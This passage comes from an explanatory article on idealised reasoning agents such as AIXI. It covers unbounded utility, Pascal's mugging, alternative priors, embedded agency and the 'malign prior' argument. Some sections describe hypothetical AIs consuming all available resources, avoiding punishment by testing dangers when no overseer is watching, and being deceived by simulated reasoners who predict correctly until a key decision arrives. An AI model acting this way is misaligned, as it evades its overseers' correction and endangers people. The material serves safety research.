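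|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10$ | $2^{-101}$ | about $4\times10^{-30}$ |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ | $2^{-102}$ | about $2\times10^{-21}$ |
| 3 | $10^{10^{10}}$ | $2^{-103}$ | a number with about ten billion digits |

The first two hypotheses add little to the expected utility, but the third adds more than anything the agent could achieve with ordinary resources. The fourth exceeds the third by an even larger margin, so the sum grows without limit.

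Prediction avoids this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Pascal's Muggle* that the problem arises only when the payoff is very large. A hypothesis only 332 bits long has a low enough weight to cancel a payoff of a googol ($10^{100}$), and a detailed story about a stranger with magic powers could easily be that long. To cancel a payoff of a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$), the hypothesis would need more than a googol bits.

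### De Blanc's two proofs

Peter de Blanc proved that making the prior steeper, for example by dividing the weight by a thousand for each extra bit, does not solve the problem if a program can calculate the penalty.

The first proof, in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concerns an agent that feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, $k$. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. The hypotheses' probabilities need not be computable, but some program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound for each. The utility function is unbounded, and a program can calculate lower bounds on its absolute value that are themselves unbounded.

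Let $B(x)$ be the largest number that any of the first $x$ programs in a list outputs when given $k$, ignoring programs that never halt. $B$ resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that a halting machine of a given size can output. It exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it exceeded some computable function only finitely often, adding a constant to that function would give a computable function $F$ that was always larger than $B$. But some program finds its own position $p$ in the list and outputs $F(p)$. This program is among the first $p$, so $B(p)$ is at least $F(p)$, contradicting the assumption that $F$ is always larger.

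De Blanc then turns each program in the list that answers into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats all the results the agent has seen, and for any new input it outputs the first number whose utility is, in size, at least what the program outputs for $k$. Since this construction is mechanical, there is a computable function $q$ such that every hypothesis built from the first $j$ programs has probability at least $1/q(j)$. $B$ reaches or exceeds $q$ infinitely often, and each time it does, some hypothesis has

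$$\text{probability}\times\text{size of utility}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{q(j)}\times B(j)\;\ge\;1$$

If a computable utility function is unbounded, its expected utilities are sums with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so they cannot converge. More data cannot help, because the hypotheses that produce these terms are consistent with all of the data.

The second proof, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers agents that act over an infinite sequence of steps and whose utility depends only on what they perceive. It requires that a program can read the beginning of a percept sequence and certify a minimum utility that holds whatever comes next, and that there is no upper limit on the minimums it can certify. For example, suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at each step, and the agent's utility is the number of zeros before the first 1, or zero if no 1 ever appears.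 Once the first 1 appears, the utility is known.

De Blanc constructs environments that reproduce the agent's history and then play back a percept sequence with enormous utility, whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected utility is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The agent then has no basis for choosing one policy over another.

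AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards lie between fixed limits and either its lifetime is finite or it discounts the future. Wyeth and Hutter require general utility functions to be continuous, which has the same effect. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, every continuous utility function on its infinite histories is bounded. The utility function in the screen example isn't continuous, because utility grows without limit as the first 1 comes later, but is zero if a 1 never comes.

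The 2009 theorem applies only to utility functions defined on percepts. De Blanc considers this restriction perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, comparing it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. When utility is defined on world states, whether expected utilities converge depends on the function. They converge if utility is 1 for a tidy room and 0 otherwise, but not if utility is the number of happy people in the world, because a short program can simulate a power tower of tens of happy people, even if the agent never sees any of them.

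A better way of comparing infinite sums would not remove every difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected utility, so the gamble is better than any finite payoff. Since every payoff it can produce is finite, someone who plays it would want to exchange the result for a new play, however well the first one turned out. The forum essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* concludes that unbounded utilities probably require giving up probability as a way to represent uncertainty.

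### Pascal's mugging

An agent that considers only finitely many hypotheses always gets a finite expected utility, but the hypotheses with the largest payoffs can still dominate its choices. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an example named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In the example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the agent hands over five dollars.

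The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger, but the program that computes it is short. Even if the stranger's story is so complex that its probability has as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability hardly reduces the payoff.

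Several readers replied that the possibilities should cancel, since the stranger might equally well kill the people because the agent paid. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly. If the stranger's words make one outcome more probable than the other by even $10^{-100}$, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else. The problem also arises without a stranger, because the agent's prior already contains such hypotheses, and some of them will make one ordinary action slightly more promising than another.

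### Spending the universe on physics

A short forum story applies this to experiments. People build an AI with roughly utilitarian goals, and it becomes vastly more intelligent. It notices odd edge cases in physics that offer a slim chance of expanding far beyond the known universe. Because the payoff would be enormous, it spends all the universe's resources on improving its model of fundamental physics.

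This AI would keep searching for a way out even after an enormous number of failures. Suppose its resources could otherwise support $10^{80}$ centuries of good life, a very rough figure that Yudkowsky uses, and that finding a way out would yield a googolplex of them. Even if the chance of success starts at $2^{-1000}$ and halves with every failed experiment, the search stays worthwhile until about $3\times10^{100}$ experiments have failed. The visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so the AI would run out of material first. An agent with bounded rewards can stop exploring after a moderate number of failures.

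Since nearly all this AI's expected utility comes from finding a way out, it would avoid anything that lowered its chance of doing so. Suppose an experiment would double that chance if the AI survived. The AI would run the experiment if the risk of destruction were 40%, because its overall chance would become 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was, but not if the risk were 60%, because its chance would become 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times what it was.

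One reader observed that the AI would also be cautious about losing resources if its ability to improve its physics were not proportional to the share of the universe it controlled. If its chance of success grew with the square root of that share, half the universe would give it 71% of the chance that the whole universe would, so it would prefer a guaranteed half to a coin flip between everything and nothing.

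*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a web essay, argues that a rational agent would not start such a search merely because somebody suggested that its universe was a simulation. The essay claims that the agent cannot assign a probability to every possible size of an outer universe, because infinitely many positive probabilities have no sensible total. But they can add up to 1, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does, and the Solomonoff prior assigns its weights in this way. An agent with that prior gives some weight to outer universes of every computable size before anybody mentions them.

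### Limiting utility

De Blanc considers bounded utility perhaps the simplest remedy, because it guarantees that expected utilities converge. It also limits how far the agent will go for a long shot. Suppose a safe option has utility $u$, the bound is $b$, and a gamble yields nearly $b$ if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent gambles when the probability of success is above about $u/b$:

| Bound divided by safe utility | Lowest acceptable chance of success | Chance in bits |
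|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| $10^{30}$ | $10^{-30}$ | 100 |
| No bound | anything above zero | no limit |

A bound on utility therefore gives little protection to an agent far below it. If the bound were a googolplex and the AI in the story could secure only $10^{80}$, the AI would behave almost exactly as if there were no bound. If the bound is too low, however, the agent reaches it early and has no reason to do anything more.

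Beckstead and Thomas examine other drawbacks. In their main example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of surviving the night. An expected-utility maximiser can avoid accepting ever longer odds only if the value he places on additional years is bounded. With such a bound, he must at some point refuse to lower his chances slightly, however many additional years he is offered in return.

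The bound also makes the agent extremely cautious when its utility is near the maximum. If $10^{10}$ happy years are almost as good as life can get, the agent prefers a coin flip between $10^{10}$ happy years and an hour of misery to a coin flip between $10^{80}$ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. An agent that values lives everywhere may also consider helping people on Earth almost worthless if enough good things have already happened in distant galaxies.

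An agent near its utility bound can also focus too much on unlikely hypotheses in which things are going badly. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe an equally happy past. If the records are correct, the world is already close to the bound, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost no utility. Helping even a few people adds much more if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past, because the world is then far below the bound. The agent may therefore choose a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone if the records are correct.

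The same reasoning gives such an agent a motive to investigate. Suppose its utility is $1-10^{-12}$ if all is well, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its utility is only 0.5 and that an investigation would let it repair the damage. The investigation is worth about $5\times10^{-10}$, roughly 500 times as much as any further improvement to a world where all is well. But it is not worth even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, so the agent would investigate persistently and very carefully.

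In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a forum participant proposed a softer limit, under which a scenario's utility could not exceed its complexity. Another participant replied that a short program could search through scenarios until it found one with enormous utility under the agent's utility function. The first participant pointed out that the search would require computing the utility, which is impossible if the utility depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

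De Blanc mentions a similar exception. If utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, it is unbounded, but de Blanc states that expected utilities are finite. This is true for a steep prior such as de Blanc's example, which gives the $i$-th program in a list a weight of $2^{-i}$. It is false for ordinary weights of $2^{-K}$, because the average description length under that prior is infinite.

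### Penalising influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. If one person controls the fate of $N$ others, only about one person in $N$ can be in that position, so an agent should start with a probability of roughly $1/N$ that it is in control. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The penalty offsets the larger stakes, so promising more lives no longer makes the stranger's offer more attractive.

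It isn't enough on its own. If the agent gives probability $1/N$ to saving $N$ lives, for every possible $N$, each possibility adds one life to the total, and infinitely many of them add up to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the simplicity prior. A hypothesis $h$ with stakes of $N$ then contributes at most about

$$\frac{2^{-K(h)}}{N}\times N=2^{-K(h)}$$

and these contributions have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorems don't apply to this prior, because no program can calculate a suitable lower limit on the weights. Some short programs simulate populations so large that $N$ grows faster than any computable function of their length.

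The drawback is that the agent can become unable to learn that it has great influence. In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger claims he can save a googolplex lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. The agent still can't believe him, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits of evidence, and human senses couldn't deliver that much. A physicist with the same prior would have to reject simple equations that explained dark energy perfectly if the equations implied that we could have a googolplex descendants.

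When the stakes are the size of the visible universe, a realistic amount of evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky estimates the prior probability that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far control the fate of $10^{80}$ future centuries of life at about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a megabit per second.

An agent with this prior can also act sensibly without believing the stranger. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times as probable if he is honest as if he is lying. The probability of his claim then rises from $1/N$ to about $10^9/N$, so the expected number of lives saved by paying him is about a billion, whatever $N$ is. Yudkowsky finds it odd to pay while considering the claim almost certainly false, and describes the proposal as an open problem.

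Hanson's argument also relies on counting people. If the stranger threatens a number of units of disutility instead, as one forum participant suggested, there may not be many victims who could equally well have been in the agent's place. Yudkowsky instead proposes counting points in the network of causes and effects. This covers more cases, but it still requires the large payoff to involve many such points.

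### Penalising computing time

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\text{ outputs }x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to output the string $x$. Filan and colleagues prove that the strings that no program can output within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. This is because the weight of each such string is divided by at least $t$, and the original weights sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality.

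A prior that penalises running time helps when large payoffs take a long time to compute. Simulating $N$ people takes at least $N$ steps, so a program whose payoff is $N$ contributes no more than about $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to expected utility, as with the leverage penalty. But if utility is the square of the number of people, the program can contribute up to $N$ times as much, and the sum diverges again. The prior also doesn't help if the agent values a message on a screen that reads "3↑↑↑3 points", because printing the message takes only a few steps.

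The speed prior works fairly well for prediction. Filan and colleagues show that for sequences generated by a reasonably fast program, its number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps, while Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many errors. However, computing their version of the prior can take doubly exponential time.

Yudkowsky questions whether explanations that take longer to compute are less likely to be true. A program that paints the galaxies as small lights on a backdrop could produce the same pictures as a full simulation in far fewer steps. If it needed $10^{60}$ times fewer, the speed prior would favour it by about 200 bits. An agent using this prior could not correct this by looking at the sky, because both programs produce the same pictures. If the agent cared about distant galaxies, it would act as though they almost certainly did not exist.

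### Ignoring small probabilities

The agent could also treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result then depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes, since any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. In the earlier example with one safe hypothesis and 32 fatal ones, the fatal hypotheses had a combined probability of 2/3, or 1/48 each. An agent that ignored every hypothesis with a probability below 1/40 would ignore all 32 and press the button.

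Others can also exploit someone who follows the rule. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a man who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die. The man wins a penny if it lands on 1 to 19 and loses a vast sum if it lands on 20. He accepts every time the friend makes this offer, because his rule treats the chance of losing as zero. After 20 rolls, there is a 64% chance that he has lost the vast sum at least once.

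An agent running experiments could ruin itself the same way without an opponent. If it ignores risks of one in a million, and each experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything, it will treat each one as perfectly safe. But a million such experiments, if independent, have a 63% chance of ending in destruction. The agent can avoid this mistake by applying the threshold to its whole plan instead of to each step, but only if it can foresee the later experiments when planning.

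Beckstead and Thomas avoid the first problem, that of fine divisions, by having the agent ignore the best and worst tails of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But the agent still behaves oddly near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001 and utility is unbounded, the agent ignores a prize with a probability just below 0.00001, but will give up any guaranteed good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

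### When enormous payoffs lead to experiments

An ideal agent with unbounded utility may have no well-defined preference for experiments, because the expected utility of every policy can be infinite or undefined. An agent that approximates the ideal by considering only programs up to a certain length has finite expected utilities, so its incentive to experiment is clearer. The hypotheses with the largest payoffs determine what it does, and allowing programs one bit longer can introduce a much larger payoff that reverses its choice.

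Even then, the agent experiments only if experimenting affects its chance of the payoff. If a hypothesis implies that the agent will receive a googolplex whatever it does, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option and so doesn't affect the choice. If paying strangers or praying seems slightly more likely to produce the payoff than studying physics, the agent will do that instead. The AI in the story chose physics because the odd edge cases made it the most promising way to get the payoff.

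If utility is bounded, the incentive is well defined even for an ideal agent. As in the button model, it depends on how much better the best possible outcome is than the safe option.

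## Hypotheses that place the agent inside the world

So far the agent has stood outside the world it acts on. In AIXI's formula, actions are inputs to every program, so no program has to compute them. In a real machine, circuits inside the world compute the actions, and damage to those circuits can change or stop the actions. Researchers call an agent like AIXI "Cartesian", after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the material world. They call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it reasons about.

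AIXI has no exact hypothesis about itself, because its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, has the same limitation, because it takes far longer to run than any program it considers. Either agent can study the machine that runs it, but only as one more object in the world.

### The anvil argument

The best-known worry about such an agent is that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) draws on Yudkowsky's argument and presents it as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. The agent may know exactly how an anvil would crush its machine, but it does not regard the machine as what makes its decisions, so it has no reason to expect the decisions to stop. Its expectations depend on its experience. It might expect to see more clearly without its camera if dirt has often covered the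 lens, or to lift heavier objects without its robot body if that body is clumsy.

Bensinger doubts that ordinary experience could teach AIXI that its percepts can stop. He argues that for any program that outputs the agent's past percepts and then stops, a shorter one outputs the same percepts and keeps producing more. Cole Wyeth replies in a comment that AIXI's hypotheses do include programs that stop producing percepts, and that such a program could sometimes be the most plausible. An AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger anonymously adds that a program that outputs darkness and the lowest reward forever would deter the agent just as well.

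Bensinger's count treats death as an exception to a pattern, like the one exploding button on a panel. A program that simulates the physical world needs no such exception. It must specify where in the world the percepts come from, which takes the same number of bits whatever happens later. If it reads them from a wire inside the machine, it outputs only zeros once the anvil cuts the wire. A program that instead reads the light arriving at the camera's location would keep showing the room after the camera was gone. Both programs fit everything the agent has seen, so their relative odds depend only on the prior.

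### Which harms give warning

Like Cohen, Catt and Hutter, the anonymous specialist compares training an agent to raising a child. Teachers would give AIXI very low rewards whenever it tried something dangerous. The specialist thinks AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager because it explores no more than is rational.

This works better for some harms than for others, as Bensinger's examples show:

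| Harm | Does it give warning? |
|---|---|
| Falling into a volcano | Yes. Teachers can lower the reward with each step towards the rim. |
| Damage to one arm | Yes. The agent loses some control and can observe the loss. |
| Falling off a cliff during a mountain rescue | Very little. The work takes the agent to the edge, and one wrong movement is final. |
| Erasing its own recent memories | No. The agent forgets the lesson along with everything else. |
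| A danger its teachers don't know about | No. Nobody punishes the approach. |

Even where teachers can give a warning, the agent may draw the wrong lesson. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step, and its teachers cut its reward to 0 for ten steps whenever it leans over a cliff. It thinks there is a 10% chance that something at the bottom would raise its reward to 1 for good, and otherwise it expects another ten bad steps. With $N$ steps ahead of it, jumping looks worthwhile when

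$$0.1\times 0.1\,N>0.9\times 9,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N>810$$

If the agent knew that a bad fall would end its rewards forever, it would have to be 90% sure of the prize before risking the fall, no matter how long its future might be. Teachers could threaten it with a punishment as large as all the reward it might still collect. But Bensinger points out that the agent may notice that it is punished only when somebody's hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is around.

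An agent can learn more from partial damage. One reader imagined an AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Whenever somebody destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act there. After a few losses, it has evidence for a short rule that a destroyed machine never works again. The rule also covers the last machine, and a program that exempts that machine needs extra bits.

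Another reader imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs always match AIXI's decisions. If AIXI made a harmless change to the computer and saw that the effects of its own actions changed too, it could conclude that it should take good care of the computer. Bensinger found this reasonable but replied that AIXI would still regard the computer as a tool. A person who sees what a drug does to somebody else's brain can infer what it would do to their own, but AIXI can't make that inference because it doesn't regard itself as the same kind of thing as any brain or computer.

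### Learning from interference

Wyeth has proposed a change to AIXI that lets it learn more from such experiments. Suppose the agent decides to raise its left arm, but an electrode that engineers put in its circuits makes it raise its right arm instead. Ordinary AIXI treats raising the right arm as its own past action and plans from there, so it learns what raising the right arm does but nothing about the electrode.

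Wyeth's version ignores the record of its actions. At each step it works out from its percepts alone what it would have chosen at every earlier step. If its camera shows that something else happened, the interference must be a feature of the world, and the agent can learn which physical events cause it. Let $f$ be the rule by which interference changes actions, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with that rule built in. Wyeth proves that

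$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

where $\pi$ is ordinary AIXI, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the modified agent and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the modified agent under interference. In other words, the modified agent does exactly as well under interference as ordinary AIXI would in a world where the interference was one of the rules of the game.

Engineers would tamper with the agent's circuits in harmless ways before giving it powerful tools. The agent could then infer that an anvil would spoil all its later actions, without believing that the circuits do its thinking. Both the engineers and the agent have to get through this stage safely, since AIXI can also make fatal mistakes in $\mu_f$ before it has learned the rules. The theorem doesn't cover damage to the agent's memory of its percepts, from which it recalculates its choices. A real machine would only approximate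 AIXI, so some of its recalculated choices would differ from its original ones even without interference, and Wyeth has not proved how the machine would respond to these differences.

### Existential despair

An agent that learned too much physics might have the opposite problem. In the 2011 forum essay *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to doubt that its decisions have any effect.

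Christiano imagines the agent in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. The universe outside follows simple laws from a simple starting point, and the agent can infer both. The computer in the box is part of this universe, so the laws already determine every signal it sends. Christiano compares three models, all of which predict the agent's percepts perfectly:

| Model | Effect of the agent's outputs | Extra bits |
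|---|---|---|
| 1 | They set the signal on the output wire | about 10,000 |
| 2 | None | 0 |
| 3 | None, except that one string of 19 bits brings a large reward | perhaps 100 |

Model 1 is longer than Model 2 because it has to specify where the output wire is and replace the wire's signal with the agent's outputs. Christiano considers 10,000 bits optimistic for this. The agent therefore considers Model 2 about $2^{10000}$ times as probable as Model 1. The figure for Model 3 is a guess that allows for the string and some code.

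Under Model 2 every action leads to the same rewards, so Model 2 doesn't affect the agent's choice. If Model 1 were the only other model, the agent would still behave sensibly. But Model 3 has about $2^{9900}$ times the weight of Model 1, so the agent tries the string. When no reward arrives, it moves on to a Model 4 with a different string. More than $2^{9000}$ strings are short enough for such a model to outweigh Model 1, so the agent would never finish testing them.

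Christiano doesn't expect the agent to work through the strings in exactly this way, because other strange models would also affect its behaviour. But those models would be arbitrary, and so would the behaviour. An agent in this state experiments constantly and ignores real dangers, because the theory it believes implies that its actions can't do harm.

One reader objected that the strange models should cancel, since for every model that rewards a string there is one of about the same length that punishes it. But as with Pascal's mugging, they would have to cancel almost exactly, because a 1% difference in weight between the two would still outweigh Model 1 by thousands of bits. Bounded rewards also prevent exact cancellation, because an agent that is already doing well has more to lose from a string than to gain. Such an agent would avoid strings instead of trying them.

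Wyeth objects that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so a program that uses them is simpler than one that has to compute them from physics. This depends on how much the physical program has to describe. In Christiano's universe, the simple laws produce the computer and its outputs without any extra description, while Model 1 still has to specify where the wire is. A more realistic agent would model only its surroundings. To predict its own outputs, it might have to describe the contents of its computer's memory, which could take far more than 10,000 bits and would then make Model 1 shorter. Model 2 does not exist for AIXI itself, because no program can compute AIXI's outputs.

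Christiano also considers whether limited computing power might save the agent by leading it to favour Model 1. The agent can check Model 1 against the signal on the output wire at almost every step, but it can't simulate the whole universe, so it can check only a few of Model 2's predictions. If it treats each unchecked bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, Model 2 loses a factor of 2 per bit, and its 10,000-bit lead is gone after 10,000 unchecked bits. Christiano thinks it would be unwise to rely on limited computing power. A sensible reasoner gives some fixed probability to a good theory being exactly right, even where it can't do the calculation. The agent might also observe its own circuits and see the causes of its outputs. And if it did accept Model 1, it would again believe that it controls the output wire whatever happens to the machine, which is the mistake behind the anvil argument.

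### Reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Christiano published another argument about programs that simulate whole universes, concluding that the Solomonoff prior is "malign" because some of its hypotheses contain intelligent beings who would try to manipulate anyone who used it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with the example of using the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person's surroundings, and another our whole universe. A third might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The prior penalises only length, so the third program's enormous running time doesn't count against it.

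The argument has four premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent reasoners evolve.
2. Some of these reasoners realise that their universe is simple, and that programs which read data out of it therefore have weight in the prior.
3. They care about what happens in other universes, and they can control a part of their own that a short program would read.
4. They can work out who is using the prior and for what decisions. They output correct predictions until an important decision arrives, and then output whatever prediction serves their purposes.

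Suppose that, in the button model, the reasoners' programs had half of the agent's belief and the other programs gave the button an 85% chance of working. The agent would normally take the safe action, which is worth 0.9. But if the reasoners' programs predicted that the button would certainly work, the agent would put the overall chance of it working at 92.5% and press it.

Other hypotheses that copy the real world up to a certain moment need extra bits to specify when the change comes, but the reasoners' program doesn't. Xu points out that the reasoners themselves form the plan to predict well and then deceive, so it isn't written into the program.

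The program has to describe their universe. Xu's estimate starts from the Game of Life, which takes as little as 6 bytes to specify in the most favourable language. A starting pattern might take another 8 bytes and a rule for reading out the data another 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a plausible range, and contrasts this with the agent's observations, which would contain at least a million bytes of information about its situation.

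But a program that simulates our universe directly must reproduce those observations too. The reasoners also have to find our universe, and the agent within it, among everything they might simulate. Their program does everything the direct program does and also simulates the reasoners' own universe, so it is shorter only if they can find the agent with fewer bits. They may be able to, because they can ignore everything that doesn't interest them. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose version of the prior favours them, and about one decision in a thousand. They could also ignore empty space. Picking out one cubic metre of the visible universe takes about 268 bits, while picking out one of a billion decision-makers takes 30, which is 238 fewer.

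| | Low estimate (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reasoners' universe | 80 | 8,000 |
| Saved by ignoring most universes | 20 | 30 |
| Saved by ignoring unimportant decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Saved by ignoring empty space | 0 | 238 |

These estimates are too rough to settle which program has more weight. With the 128-bit universe and the highest savings, the reasoners' program has $2^{150}$ times the weight of the direct one, but with the lowest savings, the direct program has $2^{98}$ times the weight of theirs.

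In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) reaches a similar comparison after initially rejecting the argument. Wyeth thinks the key question is whether the laws of the reasoners' universe take more bits than a pointer to our planet. Wyeth quotes a reply by Wei Dai, who assumes that both universes have the same laws and that the reasoners run a trillion simulations of ours. If pointing to each simulation takes as many bits as pointing to the original, the simulations together have about $2^{40}$ times the original's weight. This result also requires the starting conditions to be about equally simple and civilisations like the reasoners' to be common.

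Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw but depends on strong assumptions. The reasoners' universe must be simple, produce life early without having it written into the program, and contain enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants must care strongly about other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals in further ones. Wyeth also argues that the agent would slowly learn from each important moment that passed without interference. Dai anticipates this objection by suggesting that, after interfering with a simulation, the reasoners could stop it and start a new one from the point the real world had reached, so their total weight wouldn't fall. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

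Another objection, from the blogger nostalgebraist's *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the reasoners would have to understand the prior well enough to control its output, with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A reader replied that such gaps are very common, since algorithms for the same problem differ widely in efficiency. A third objection is that reasoners with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with length that a single simple universe might dominate any particular decision.

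A limit on running time would exclude the reasoners, but one of Wyeth's readers pointed out that it would also exclude our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. Another reader suggested that an agent could make manipulation pointless by refusing to respond to it. The reply was that an agent needs beliefs to recognise manipulation, and its beliefs come from the same prior.

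David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument could replace the part about Solomonoff's method. Wyeth at first thought, similarly, that if a good prior gives weight to simulators, perhaps we should too. But Wyeth now sees a specific fault in Solomonoff's prior, which is that it doesn't assume a brain or a computer is doing the predicting. It therefore doesn't make data from inside a star any less likely than data from a camera. A predictor using this prior would be surprised to find itself attached to a robot, and the reasoners' hypothesis helps to explain that surprise.

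### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes the agent in the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole "universe" that outputs the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent is uncertain about its own policy, and when it considers an action, it infers what the world is probably like if it takes that action.

This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that is 90% sure its copy will choose as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

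A simplicity prior produces such links between policies and environments by itself. If a policy and an environment each take 1,000 bits to describe but share 900 of them, a program that describes both needs about 1,100 bits instead of 2,000. The paper proves that on every reference machine there are policies and environments linked as strongly as one likes.

For the agent's predictions to be reliable, its hypotheses must include the true universe, with the agent in it. This is hard when two agents predict each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's policy, which the first must then add to its own hypotheses, and so on. The paper avoids this regress with an oracle, an imaginary device that makes predictions about programs that may themselves query it. The oracle uses randomness to avoid paradoxes. If a program queries the oracle about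 its own next action and then does the opposite, the oracle can assign equal probability to both actions. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists, and that agents using it come to predict each other correctly.

Such an agent can avoid existential despair. Its choices matter even under a theory in which physics determines its outputs, because choosing an action is evidence that the universe is one in which that action and its consequences occur. But the dogmatic prior becomes more dangerous. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its belief to universes where it never presses a certain button, 0.9% to universes where it presses and never gets reward again, and 0.1% to universes where it presses and does well. Pressing rules out the first group, which leaves a 90% chance of never getting reward again. Hell therefore needs only 0.9% of the agent's belief to have this effect, whereas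 in the earlier construction it needed more than 90%. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy, some prior of this kind makes the agent follow it.

The paper leaves safe exploration as an open problem. Its ideal agents are uncomputable and must all use the same oracle. It also sets aside the possibility that the agent or its environment might alter the agent's policy, so it doesn't address the anvil problem.

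### Would world-state utility help?

One of Bensinger's readers argued that the problem of self-knowledge goes away if utility depends on a model of the world instead of on percepts, because the agent can then find itself in the model. Another reader said they had no idea how to write a program that could find a copy of itself in a model.

A world-state utility function improves how the agent values its own destruction. An agent that wants a tidy room can care what happens to the room after its last percept, so it has a reason to protect its machine if the room's tidiness depends on that machine. But the utility function doesn't change the prior. In Mennen's construction, each program still receives the agent's actions from outside, so the agent may still believe that it can keep tidying after the anvil has fallen. The utility function also doesn't prevent despair, because Model 2 is just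 as short and the agent's outputs have no more effect in it than before.

A utility function that counted only real rooms might help most against the reasoners. Nothing the agent did inside a simulation would change the utility directly, so the reasoners' programs would have no effect on its choices. But the designer would need a procedure that recognises simulated rooms in any program, which is at least as hard as recognising rooms. The reasoners could also bribe the agent by tidying real rooms in their own universe whenever the simulated agent did what they wanted.

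## Whether the agent can learn which goal was meant

Nobody knows how to write a utility function that identifies the tidy room in every program. Designers could instead give the agent evidence about the goal by rewarding it whenever the room is tidy, letting it watch people tidying, or asking people which of two rooms they prefer. The agent might learn its goal from this evidence, just as it already learns about its world from observations. But different goals can fit the same evidence, and then the prior determines which one the agent considers more likely.

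### The box and the camera

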